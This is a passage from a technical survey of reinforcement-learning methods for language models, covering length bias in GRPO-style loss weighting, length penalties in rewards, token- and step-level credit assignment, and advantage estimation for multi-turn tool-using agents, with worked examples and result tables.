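The first part of the warning is right, but the second doesn't follow mathematically. When the responses come from the current policy and every token has equal weight, the average update raises the success rate. It favours longer responses only if they are more often correct. A long response gets a large total reward if it is correct and a large total penalty if it is wrong.

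A more specific concern is that wrong responses are often longer than correct ones. In the example, the correct response contributes 300 × 1.73 = 519 to the sum of advantages over all tokens, while the wrong ones contribute −1,700 × 0.58 = −986. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, restore the balance by averaging the reward over tokens when they compute the baseline. Only 300 of the 2,000 tokens belong to a correct response, so the baseline is 0.15. Before rescaling, each correct token gets 0.85 and each wrong one gets −0.15, and the two sides cancel. (The developers of the coding agent SWE-2 also use a length-weighted baseline.)

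Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, measured this imbalance during training. With a token average, the loss stayed well above zero, which they took as evidence of a skewed gradient. But the value of the loss doesn't show the gradient's direction. In the example, the loss would be (986 − 519)/2,000 = 0.23 even in a fully on-policy update whose average direction is correct. The imbalance is more likely to cause trouble through noise, or when the program makes several updates from one batch.

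Their own method averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong responses, then weights each average by the number of responses of that kind. Longer responses still count for more within each kind, but the rewards and penalties balance. They compared the three rules on five mathematics tests and one programming test, with other settings fixed. The table gives the best average accuracy during training and the accuracy at the final step, in percent.

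| Model and training data | Average per response (GRPO) | Average over tokens (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, final 34.5 | 36.0, final 33.6 | 36.3, final 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, final 31.7 | 35.4, final 32.9 | 34.2, final 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, final 44.8 | 48.8, final 43.6 | 49.3, final 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, final 46.1 | 48.4, final 43.5 | 48.8, final 46.4 |

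Huang and colleagues conclude that a token average works better when response lengths vary widely, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that a per-response average works better when wrong responses are much longer than correct ones, as with Qwen3-1.7B. The evidence for the first claim is weak, since the token average finished behind on one of the two datasets. The evidence for the second is clearer, since the token average declined late in training on Qwen3-1.7B. The balanced rule had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings.

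### Other measurements of length

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found the long wrong responses that Dr. GRPO's developers had predicted, but only in one of two models. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's rule, wrong responses became much longer than correct ones and training was unstable. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters trained stably. They attribute the difference to how much response lengths vary for a single prompt. Dividing by length matters little when the lengths are similar. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean in the Qwen model and 0.45 times the mean in the DeepSeek model.

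GSPO, which uses one importance ratio per response, also divides by length. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, multiply each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. Their method, LUSPO, produced longer responses and higher accuracy:

| Model | GSPO, accuracy and tokens | LUSPO, accuracy and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, four mathematics tests | 37.3%, 2,611 | 41.3%, 3,940 |
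| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, two AIME tests | 68.0%, 6,757 | 80.0%, 11,014 |

In these experiments, dividing by length made responses shorter, whereas in the Dr. GRPO experiments it made them longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues suggest that GSPO's clip discards more wrong responses than correct ones, so the main remaining effect of the division is to favor short correct responses. When the team used GSPO to train a model that reads images, its responses became much shorter on one dataset but grew longer when they added harder mathematics problems. The tests don't show how much of LUSPO's gain came from a better update and how much from the extra reasoning in longer responses.

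The direction also depends on which responses succeed early in training. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model that lists the objects in an image. At first, short lists were more likely to have a positive advantage, so GRPO's rule pushed the model towards listing fewer objects. The developers therefore switched to Dr. GRPO's constant. In *Learning When to Think* (2026), a model chooses between a brief mode and a long reasoning mode. Its developers average over tokens because GRPO's rule would weaken the training signal for each token of the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

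### Can a weighting be both unbiased and neutral to length?

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* that policy optimization with outcome rewards cannot be both unbiased and length-invariant. According to Schwab, they make explicit assumptions about which policies the model can represent.

A small case illustrates the conflict. Suppose a prompt has a fixed set of possible responses, each with its own logit, and a rule multiplies the advantage of response $k$ by a weight $w_k$. The expected change in its logit is then proportional to

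$$\pi_k\left(f_k - \sum_j \pi_j f_j\right), \qquad f_k = w_k(R_k - b).$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, the update always points in the direction that raises the success rate fastest only if the per-token weight $w_k$ is equal across all correct responses and equal across all wrong responses. But for a response's total weight, summed over its tokens, not to depend on its length $T_k$, $w_k$ must be proportional to $1/T_k$. Both conditions can hold only if all correct responses have the same length and all wrong responses have the same length, which almost never happens with real text.

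The case assumes that training can change the probability of each response independently. If the probabilities of two correct responses always rise and fall together, giving the responses different weights may do no harm. Huang and colleagues' balanced rule meets the first condition in a large group, because its weights are nearly constant within each kind of response. It therefore keeps the average update for a single prompt in the correct direction, but it can change how much that prompt counts relative to others.

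### An update that lowers the success rate

A biased update may still improve the policy, only less directly. Schwab worked out when it makes the policy worse. His main example has one prompt and three outcomes. The success rate is 0.9, and the baseline is exactly that value. With a learning rate of 1, the numbers are:

| | Fails, length 100 | Succeeds, length 1 | Succeeds, length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
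| Probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Advantage | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected logit change, no division | −0.090 | +0.010 | +0.080 |
| Advantage divided by length | −0.009 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expected logit change, with division | −0.0019 | +0.0090 | −0.0071 |
| Resulting change in probability | +0.0003 | +0.0014 | −0.0017 |

After the division, the short success has a hundred times the weight of the long one. Most of the probability it gains comes from the long success, whose logit falls even though its advantage is positive. The failure's logit also falls, but by less. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the failure becomes slightly more likely and the success rate drops.

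Since the baseline in this example is exact, a better critic or a larger group wouldn't fix the problem. But it occurs only when lengths differ extremely. With these probabilities, the long outcomes must be more than about 33 times as long as the short success. Schwab also checked 1,176 different sets of probabilities. The update never pointed the wrong way when the long outcomes were 10 times as long, but it did in 13% of the sets when they were 100 times as long.

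Schwab proves that the reversal cannot happen in two situations. In the first, all successes have the same length and all failures have the same length, though failures may be much longer than successes. The division then changes only the size of the average update. In the second, each outcome has a fixed reward of 0 or 1, the policy can change every outcome's probability independently, and the update uses the *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the parameters change. In the example, a natural gradient step would lower the probability of failure in proportion to 0.0019. A language model does not meet the second set of conditions because all of its responses share the same parameters.

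The direction of the first update can be a poor guide to the final result. Schwab simulated a small decision process with nine possible paths, one that took a single step and eight that took 50 to 150. The average reward started at 0.855. After 512 attempts, it had risen by 0.021 without the division and fallen by 0.004 with it. But after 8,192 attempts, it was 0.955 without the division and 0.971 with it.

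### Length penalties in the reward

The effects above come from the loss, but length can also change because the reward depends on it, sometimes by accident. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a fixed critic supplied the reward and gave lower scores to longer responses, even when they were equally correct. Without correction, responses became 35% shorter during training. With the strongest correction, they became 34% longer.

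Developers also penalize length deliberately. DAPO's penalty is zero until a response comes within a set distance of the length limit, then grows steadily to −1 at the limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens and a distance of 2,000, a response of 9,000 tokens loses 0.5 of reward. The penalty changes the reward and therefore the advantage, unlike a change to the loss weights.

Penalties added to the reward can interact badly with GRPO. Suppose all four responses to a prompt are wrong and one of them loses 0.1 for its length. All four would have an advantage of zero without the penalty, but the penalty gives the long response −1.73 and the others +0.58. The update then reinforces wrong responses for being short. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 would not change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

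Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, avoid this by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$R' = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,T/\bar{T}},$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the group's average length and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A wrong response with a reward of zero still gets zero, however short it is. Their method, GR³, compared with others as follows:

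| Training | AIME 2024, accuracy and tokens | MATH-500, accuracy and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| Fixed limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Penalty added for correct responses only | 41.3%, 10,412 | 60.5%, 1,265 |
| GR³ | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

The fixed limit hurt most on the hard problems of AIME, while the penalty for correct responses hurt on the easier ones, where it led to shallow reasoning.

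A moderate length penalty can save tokens and improve accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained models with penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a penalty, when its responses exceeded 12,000 tokens. Longer reasoning made the model's most common answer correct on more problems, but its individual answers also varied more.

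Another approach, GFPO, samples many responses and trains only on the shortest. Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce its reduction in response length, and their responses grew longer instead. They suspect that discarding long responses also discards the long wrong ones that training should penalize. *QLPO* (2026) adds that if most of the tokens in the kept responses come from wrong ones, the update can push the policy away from short responses. The net weight on the kept responses matters because the log-probability gradients of a selected subset don't average to zero.

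Responses can also grow longer on prompts that contribute no gradient. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that the model already answered correctly every time, where GRPO's advantages are zero. Responses to these questions still grew longer and used words such as "however" and "wait" more often. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns this habit on hard problems and carries it over to easy ones. The effect of GRPO's length bias on other prompts could have spread to these questions in the same way, but responses also grew longer in supervised training, which uses no advantages.

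Their remedy acts only on groups in which every response is correct. It truncates any response more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average and rescores it. If the cut removes the answer, the response counts as wrong, which gives the group a training signal against unusual length. Combined with two changes that stabilize training, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 from 30.0% to 52.2% and shortened the average response from 15,498 tokens to 5,151.

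## What is lost when every token gets the same advantage?

Uniform credit leaves the average on-policy gradient correct but makes training noisier, because it penalizes good steps in failed responses and rewards useless steps in successful ones. Longer responses require more samples for these errors to cancel. Several methods credit the parts of a response separately. Some follow the same average gradient with less noise, while others change which behaviour training favours. Few experiments have tested whether uniform credit would improve as much if given the extra computation these methods use.

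### How much noise the other tokens add

*GTPO and GRPO-S* (Tan and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a 50-step proof with a mistake in the last step. In that response, uniform credit penalizes the 49 correct steps as much as the mistake, but it rewards the same steps in responses that succeed. If the policy finishes the proof correctly 80% of the time after those 49 steps and 30% of the time from the prompt, the steps receive an average credit of +0.5.

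The token-level advantages in a response add up to the reward minus the prompt's value, so a token's uniform credit contains its own advantage plus those of all the other tokens. Each token-level advantage averages zero given the text before it, which makes advantages at different positions uncorrelated. Their average squares therefore add up to the variance of the reward:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[A_t^2\right] = p(1-p),$$

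where $p$ is the prompt's success rate. Uniform credit has an average square of $p(1-p)$ at every single token, so its total is $T$ times as large. In the three-token word problem, where $p$ is 0.25, the average squares are:

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level advantage | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Reward minus current value | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
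| Uniform credit | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 |

If every token had a gradient of similar size, uniform credit would need about $T$ times as many responses as exact token-level credit to reach the same precision. The real factor is smaller because tokens the model is nearly certain of have almost no gradient and so add almost no noise. The number of uncertain tokens therefore matters more than the total length $T$.

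### Credit for shared beginnings

Uniform credit already distinguishes between steps when several responses in a group begin the same way. Suppose the policy samples these four responses to the word problem:

| Response | Reward | Centered advantage |
|---|---|---|
| So multiply 12 | 1 | +0.75 |
| So multiply 9 | 0 | −0.25 |
| So add 7 | 0 | −0.25 |
| So add 5 | 0 | −0.25 |

"Multiply" gets +0.75 once and −0.25 once, an average of +0.25. "Add" gets −0.25 both times, and the four credits for "So" cancel. In general, if a set $S$ of responses shares a beginning, the average credit for the shared text is

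$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}A_i = \text{mean}_S(R) - \text{mean}_{\text{group}}(R).$$

The first term estimates the value after the shared text, and the second estimates the prompt's value. A group therefore credits shared steps by their measured success rate, with no critic or step scores. (GRPO's division by length distorts these averages when the responses have different lengths.)

The argument is sound, but it applies only while the responses have identical text. If two responses agree on the next token 95% of the time, the chance that they still match after 100 tokens is 0.6%. Responses that take the same approach in different words change the same parameters, so some of the credit may carry over between them, but this is not guaranteed. After the responses diverge, each token's credit depends on the outcome of a single response.

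### Fresh continuations from every step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, create the missing comparisons deliberately. They split each training response into reasoning steps, mostly at line breaks and punctuation. At each boundary, they feed the partial response back to the policy and sample $K$ continuations, 9 by default. The average reward of the continuations estimates the value, and the change in value across a step becomes the advantage of all its tokens:

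$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k, \qquad \hat A_{\text{step}} = \hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose 2 of 9 continuations from the word problem's prompt succeed, and 7 of 9 succeed after "So multiply". Those two words get an advantage of 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56. If the response then ends with the correct answer, "12", that token gets an advantage of 1 − 0.78 = 0.22.

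The average gradient is correct for any $K$, because each estimate equals the true value on average. A small $K$ adds noise, with a variance of up to $0.5/K$ for each step. At $K = 9$ the variance is at most 0.056, well below the 0.25 of uniform credit on a problem the policy solves half the time. At $K = 1$ it can reach 0.5, which is worse than uniform credit. In the experiments, accuracy rose as $K$ went from 1 to 3 to 9.

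Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset, ahead of PPO, GRPO and RLOO, and its lead was larger on MATH. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy. Generating the continuations made each iteration up to five times slower than PPO's for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one.

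### Segments and trees

*Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by estimating values at fewer points. Its first method, SPO-chain, counts the tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9 and starts a new segment after every five of them. The value is more likely to change at these uncertain tokens. As in VinePPO, the method estimates the value at each boundary from nine continuations, and a segment's advantage is the change in value across it. Placing boundaries after every two uncertain tokens worked only slightly better than after every five, while placing them after every 100 worked much worse.

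SPO-chain also uses a *probability mask*, which applies the advantage only to the uncertain tokens. Guo and colleagues tested the mask with both kinds of credit on a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

| Tokens trained | Uniform credit (GRPO) | Segment credit (SPO-chain) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.7 | 55.0 |
| Only uncertain ones | 53.6 | 56.7 |

Assigning credit by segment adds 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. Much of GRPO's disadvantage on this task therefore came from training on tokens that the model was already nearly certain of, which can be fixed without estimating values.

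SPO-chain's mask changes the average gradient because whether a position is masked depends on which token the policy sampled. Where one token has a probability of 0.95, training ignores that token when it is sampled and updates only on the rare alternatives, so the baseline's contribution no longer averages to zero. Without the mask, SPO-chain's average gradient is correct.

Sampling continuations takes too much compute when responses contain thousands of tokens, and VinePPO and SPO-chain discard the continuations after measuring the values. SPO-tree keeps them for training. It samples six segments from the prompt, six continuations of each, and six endings for each of those, for a total of 216 responses. A segment's value is the average reward of the responses that pass through it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of the six segments sampled at the same point. The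 tree ensures that responses share beginnings, which happens only by chance in an ordinary group. With segments of 600 tokens and responses of 2,000, the tree requires about 198,000 tokens, compared with 432,000 for 216 separate responses.

Guo and colleagues trained a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a limit of 2,000 and later 4,000 tokens. They then tested it on MATH-500 with several limits:

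| Limit in testing | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

When the models have enough tokens to finish, the scores of SPO-tree and GRPO differ by four problems out of 500. SPO-tree mainly taught the model to reach the answer in fewer tokens. GRPO also ran without the probability mask, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of segment credit.

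### Scores for reasoning steps

VinePPO and SPO both measure success by letting the policy finish its response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, proves that comparing actions from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them. Critics, step scores and probability ratios are only proxies for this difference until someone checks them against continuations from the same state.

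A *process reward model* scores each reasoning step. Shao and colleagues included a variant that uses one in the paper that introduced GRPO. It normalizes the step scores over the whole group and gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones:

$$A_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\,e_j \ge t}\frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in response $i$ and $e_j$ is the position of its last token. The extra cost is one pass of the process reward model over each response, plus the cost of training that model beforehand. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this variant did better than GRPO with a single score per response.

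Scoring each step trains the policy to maximize step scores instead of the success rate. If every step in a response scores one standard deviation above the mean, the first token gets an advantage of 3 when there are three steps and 6 when there are six. Training can therefore favour extra steps that score well but contribute nothing.

Scoring each step with a process reward model does not always help. In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-Math models using GRPO with a process reward model called Skywork. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 40.7% accuracy on four mathematics tests, compared with 41.0% under ordinary GRPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.0%, compared with 51.2%.

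### Weighting tokens by entropy

Tan and Pan's method, GTPO, gives more reward to the tokens of correct responses at which the policy was uncertain. If $H_{i,t}$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$ of response $i$, the token's reward in a correct response is

$$\tilde r_{i,t} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\,\frac{H_{i,t}}{\sum_k H_{k,t}}\,d_t, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1,$$

where the sum covers the correct responses and $d_t$ is the number of them that reach position $t$. Tokens in wrong responses get zero. The program then normalizes the rewards over all tokens in the batch. If two correct responses have entropies of 1.5 and 0.5 at the same position and both weights are 0.5, their tokens get rewards of 1.25 and 0.75.

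Weighting tokens by entropy takes almost no extra computation, since the policy already computes the probabilities needed. But entropy doesn't measure whether a token helped. A model can be uncertain between two synonyms, and the 200th tokens of two responses may have nothing in common. Because entropy depends only on the text before the token, the weight can enlarge or shrink the average update at a position but not reverse it. However, the weights change how much different positions count, so the total update is no longer the gradient of the success rate.

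Tan and Pan report that GTPO outperformed DAPO in mathematics and programming. A second version, GRPO-S, also outperformed DAPO, although it only adjusts the reward for each whole response, based on that response's average entropy. Part of the gain may therefore come from favouring uncertain responses rather than from crediting tokens separately.

### Credit from the probability of the answer

When the trainer knows the correct answer, the model's own probabilities can supply a proxy for value. GRPO-VPS appends the reference answer $y^*$ after each segment of reasoning and records the probability $C_k$ that the policy gives it. The segment's advantage combines the ordinary one with the change in this probability:

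$$\tilde A_k = A + \alpha\,(C_k - C_{k-1}), \qquad \alpha = 1.2.$$

$C$ measures the policy's confidence in the answer if it had to stop reasoning at that point, not its chance of success if it continues, so a necessary reasoning step that doesn't yet point to the answer gets no extra credit. If $C$ equalled the true value, the second term would be another unbiased estimate of the same gradient, and adding it would only make the update larger.

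The method takes one extra forward pass per response. In the comparison that included Skywork, it raised GRPO's average from 41.0% to 43.6% for the smaller model and from 51.2% to 52.3% for the larger one, and shortened responses by 11% and 14%.

OPPO, the method of Li and colleagues, estimates a value at every token. It compares the token's probability when the prompt includes the reference answer with its probability when the prompt does not:

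$$\lambda_t = \frac{\hat\pi(y_t\mid x, y^*, y_{<t})}{\hat\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \log\frac{\hat V_{t+1}}{1-\hat V_{t+1}} = \log\frac{\hat V_t}{1-\hat V_t} + \log\lambda_t.$$

The change in $\hat V$ is the token's raw advantage. The starting value comes from the group's success rate.

In the word problem, every correct response contains "multiply". If seeing the answer raised that word's probability from 1/3 to 1, then $\lambda$ would be 3, the odds of success would rise from 1/3 to 1, and the estimated value would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The true value is 0.75. The estimate is too low because the exact log-odds formula compares correct responses with wrong ones, whereas OPPO compares them with all responses. Multiplying the value, rather than the odds, by $\lambda$ would give exactly 0.75, by Bayes's theorem, but the result could exceed 1 if the probabilities were imperfect.

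OPPO then replaces the sign of the raw advantage with the sign of the response's advantage, before a final normalization over the group. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 49.5% with this replacement but 43.0% without it, below GRPO's 46.4%. However, the replacement also means that OPPO still penalizes good steps in failed responses. In "So multiply 9", "multiply" would get a larger penalty than "So" because it changed the chance of success more.

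A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 60.5% over seven benchmarks with GRPO and 63.2% with OPPO. The OPPO average rose to 64.3% when a 32-billion-parameter model supplied the probabilities, though part of that gain is distillation from a stronger model. On MATH-500, OPPO's lead over GRPO grew from 0.7 points for responses of up to 256 tokens to 10.8 points for those over 1,024. This growth is consistent with the variance argument, but long responses also tend to come from harder problems.

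Li and colleagues also offer a variance guarantee, which compares OPPO's weights with the same weights before they are multiplied by $V(1-V)$. That factor is never more than 0.25, so it shrinks the signal along with the noise, and the guarantee does not cover GRPO.

### Credit from a reward model's gradient

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, take token credit from a process reward model. Their method, P2T, asks how much a step's score would change if a meaningless token replaced one of its tokens. Testing each replacement separately would take one pass per token, so P2T approximates all of them with a gradient:

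$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i}R\cdot(e_i - e_\varnothing), \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}, \qquad r_i = R_s\,(1 + \eta\,w_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the reward model's input vector for the token, $e_\varnothing$ is the vector for the meaningless one, $R_s$ is the step's score and $\eta$ is 0.5. The program adds $r_i$ to GRPO's advantage. The extra cost is a forward and a backward pass through the reward model. The added term has no baseline and rewards whatever the reward model likes, so P2T changes the objective.

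For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over seven mathematics tests was 48.0% with GRPO, 50.6% with the step scores added and 53.8% with P2T. The last gain is hard to explain because the weights in a step add up to 1, so in a step of 100 tokens the average token's reward changes by only 0.5%. Even a token with half of all the influence gets only 25% more. The choice of reward model mattered about as much as the method, with averages ranging from 50.0% to 53.8% across reward models.

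Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, stay closer to the original advantage. For each token, they estimate how much GRPO's update would raise the reward model's score, then give more weight to tokens with larger estimated gains. The weights are positive and average 1, so the token advantages keep the sign and average size of the response's original advantage. The method outperformed GRPO in all four settings tested, with the same number of responses.

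### When finer credit amplifies errors

Reward models trained on human preferences give noisy scores. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2026) argues that splitting such a score too finely can turn quirks of the reward model into strong signals for individual words.

The method first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with several variants, measures how the score changes, and sets each sentence's share using a formula from bargaining theory that keeps important sentences from getting too little. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. Scoring the variants accounts for most of the extra computation.

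With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4o-mini preferred the method's responses 53% of the time and those of ordinary PPO 36.5% of the time. When Chen and colleagues used aggressive learning rates, dividing the reward only among tokens was more likely to destabilize early training than dividing it only among sentences. Yet the token version finished with a higher reward. The evidence therefore supports the warning about stability better than it supports a general preference for coarser credit.

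### Did both sides get equal compute?

The table lists the methods that have a numerical comparison against GRPO. The models and tests differ between rows, so gains can't be compared across rows.

| Method | Extra cost | Gain over GRPO | Same average gradient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO-chain | 9 continuations per segment | 11.0 points | Only without the mask |
| SPO-tree | 216 branching responses per prompt | 11.6 points at 2,000 tokens, 0.8 at 32,000 | No |
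| GRPO-VPS | One forward pass | 2.6 and 1.1 points | No |
| OPPO | One forward pass | 2.7 points | No |
| P2T | Forward and backward pass of a reward model | 5.8 points | No |

GRPO-VPS and OPPO without a teacher add little enough computation that comparing methods at equal numbers of responses is reasonably fair. This isn't true of OPPO with the 32-billion-parameter teacher, because scoring each response twice takes more than five times as much computation as training the 4-billion-parameter policy on it. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and a training step takes about 6.

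The VinePPO experiments used 64 training responses per problem for every method, but VinePPO also sampled continuations beyond those 64. They compared training time with PPO, but not with GRPO or RLOO. Guo and colleagues compared SPO with GRPO over the same training time, and SPO performed better with both short and long responses. These SPO results are the strongest against uniform credit, but they come from models with 1.1 and 1.5 billion parameters.

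A rough calculation shows why the answer could change with the setting. Responses to MATH problems have about eight steps, so by the variance argument, exact step-level credit would cut the noise by a factor of eight at most. Estimating that credit with nine continuations from each of the eight starting points takes about as much generated text as 40 full responses. If GRPO trained on 40 more responses instead, its noise would fall about 41-fold. Uniform credit is therefore the better use of the budget if only generated text is counted.

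But continuations require no backpropagation, and generation was fast in these experiments. If step-level credit only doubles the time per iteration, GRPO could at best use that time to double its responses and halve its noise, so step-level credit could still perform better. Uniform credit compares more favourably when reasoning is long and generation takes up most of the time, and less favourably when good problems are scarce, because extra responses to a problem that the policy already solves teach it little.

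## How are advantages assigned when an agent takes many turns?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in turns. In each turn it writes a response, which may call a tool such as a search engine, and then reads the result. A training method can assign one advantage to the whole trajectory, as it would to a single response, or estimate a separate advantage for each turn. Turn-level estimates have raised success rates in several experiments, but most of those experiments changed other things too. Many turn-level methods also need an accurate critic or an environment that can return to an earlier state, and some real tasks can't be repeated.

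### What changes when a tool replies

After a tool call, the next state depends on the tool's output as well as the model's own text, and the model often can't predict that output. Trajectories are also much longer. Zhang puts them at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

The policy gradient keeps its form, but the loss must exclude the tool's output, because the policy didn't generate those tokens. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images on five tasks, including puzzles and control of a robot arm. PPO scored 0.26 overall when it also trained on the observations, little better than the untrained model's 0.21. With the observations excluded from the loss, their version of PPO scored 0.76.

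Giving every token the trajectory's advantage remains correct on average if the data are on-policy and there is no discounting. The alternatives are to assign a separate advantage to each turn, each token, or each *segment* (a stretch of text or a run of turns). The choice affects how noisy the updates are and how much they depend on a critic.

### A three-turn example

Suppose an agent answers a question in three turns:

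- It opens the task file, which always contains the same question.
- It sends a search query, which is specific or vague with equal probability. A specific query finds the right page 80% of the time and a vague one 20% of the time.
- It answers. The answer is correct 90% of the time with the right page and 10% of the time without it.

The chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 after a specific query and 0.26 after a vague one, so it is 0.5 at the start. The table shows two trajectories in which the agent sends a specific query. In one, the search finds the page and the answer is correct. In the other, the search doesn't find the page and the answer is wrong.

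| | Opens the file | Sends the query | Search result | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: change in value | 0 | +0.24 | +0.16 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Success: uniform credit | +0.50 | +0.50 | – | +0.50 | |
| Failure: change in value | 0 | +0.24 | −0.64 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Failure: uniform credit | −0.50 | −0.50 | – | −0.50 | |

The query was a good choice in both cases, but uniform credit penalizes it in the second.

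The advantages of the agent's actions no longer add up to the reward minus the prompt's value. In the successful trajectory they add up to 0.34, and the other 0.16 comes from luck in the search. This luck accounts for 41% of the reward's variance in the example.

The randomness of search results also affects critics. In a single response, an exact critic's temporal-difference error equals the advantage. In the search example, however, a critic that predicts the value before the query and after the result gives the specific query +0.40 when the search succeeds and −0.40 when it fails. These average to the correct advantage of +0.24, but only over many searches.

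### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) looks for environment states that several trajectories in a group share. According to Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, GiGPO compares the discounted returns that followed different actions from the same state and adds the result to GRPO's advantage. It needs no critic or extra sampling.

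Suppose four of eight trajectories reach the right page and three of those succeed, while the other four all fail. Ignoring discounting, the advantages for the final answer are:

| Answer after the right page | Compared with all eight | Compared with the four that reached the page |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.625 | +0.25 |
| Wrong | −0.375 | −0.75 |

The comparison within the four uses their average reward as the baseline, which estimates the value of the current state instead of the prompt's value. A correct answer gets less credit because the page had already made it likely.

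Comparing trajectories at a shared state adds nothing new when every trajectory in the group passes through that state, because the baseline is then the group mean. The comparison is impossible when only one trajectory reaches the state, so the method depends on how often states recur. Even trajectories that share an environment state may not be comparable, because two agents can be on the same web page after reading different things, and their chances of success may then differ.

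In tests by Jung and colleagues, GiGPO's average score was 1.5 points higher than GRPO's with a 2-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points lower with a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Estimating turns first and tokens second

VAGEN applies GAE twice. It first works backwards over the turns:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t^{\text{turn}} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}^{\text{turn}},$$

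where $V_t$ is the critic's prediction at the end of the agent's response in turn $t$. It then assigns $A_t^{\text{turn}}$ to the last token of that response and works backwards through the earlier tokens of the same response, with a separate $\gamma$ and $\lambda$.

Applying $\lambda$ once per turn, rather than at every token, is meant to carry a late reward back to early turns. Suppose three turns of 200 tokens each follow a response, and $\lambda = 0.99$. If $\lambda$ is applied at every token, the final reward has a weight of 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002, at the end of that response. If it is applied once per turn, the weight is 0.97.

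Because $V_t$ already takes the agent's response into account, an exact critic would make $A_t^{\text{turn}}$ average zero for every response, so the turn-level advantage alone does not measure the quality of the turn. The token-level pass accounts for the change in value during the response.

The full VAGEN method raised the overall score from 0.76 to 0.82, but it combined two-level estimation with a reward for describing the current state and predicting the next one correctly. Two-level estimation alone gave "significant but inconsistent gains", according to Wang and colleagues, and training could become unstable when intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. The estimator was the only change in just one task, redrawing an image as vector graphics code, and the score there rose from 0.78 to 0.79.

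### Values before and after a tool result

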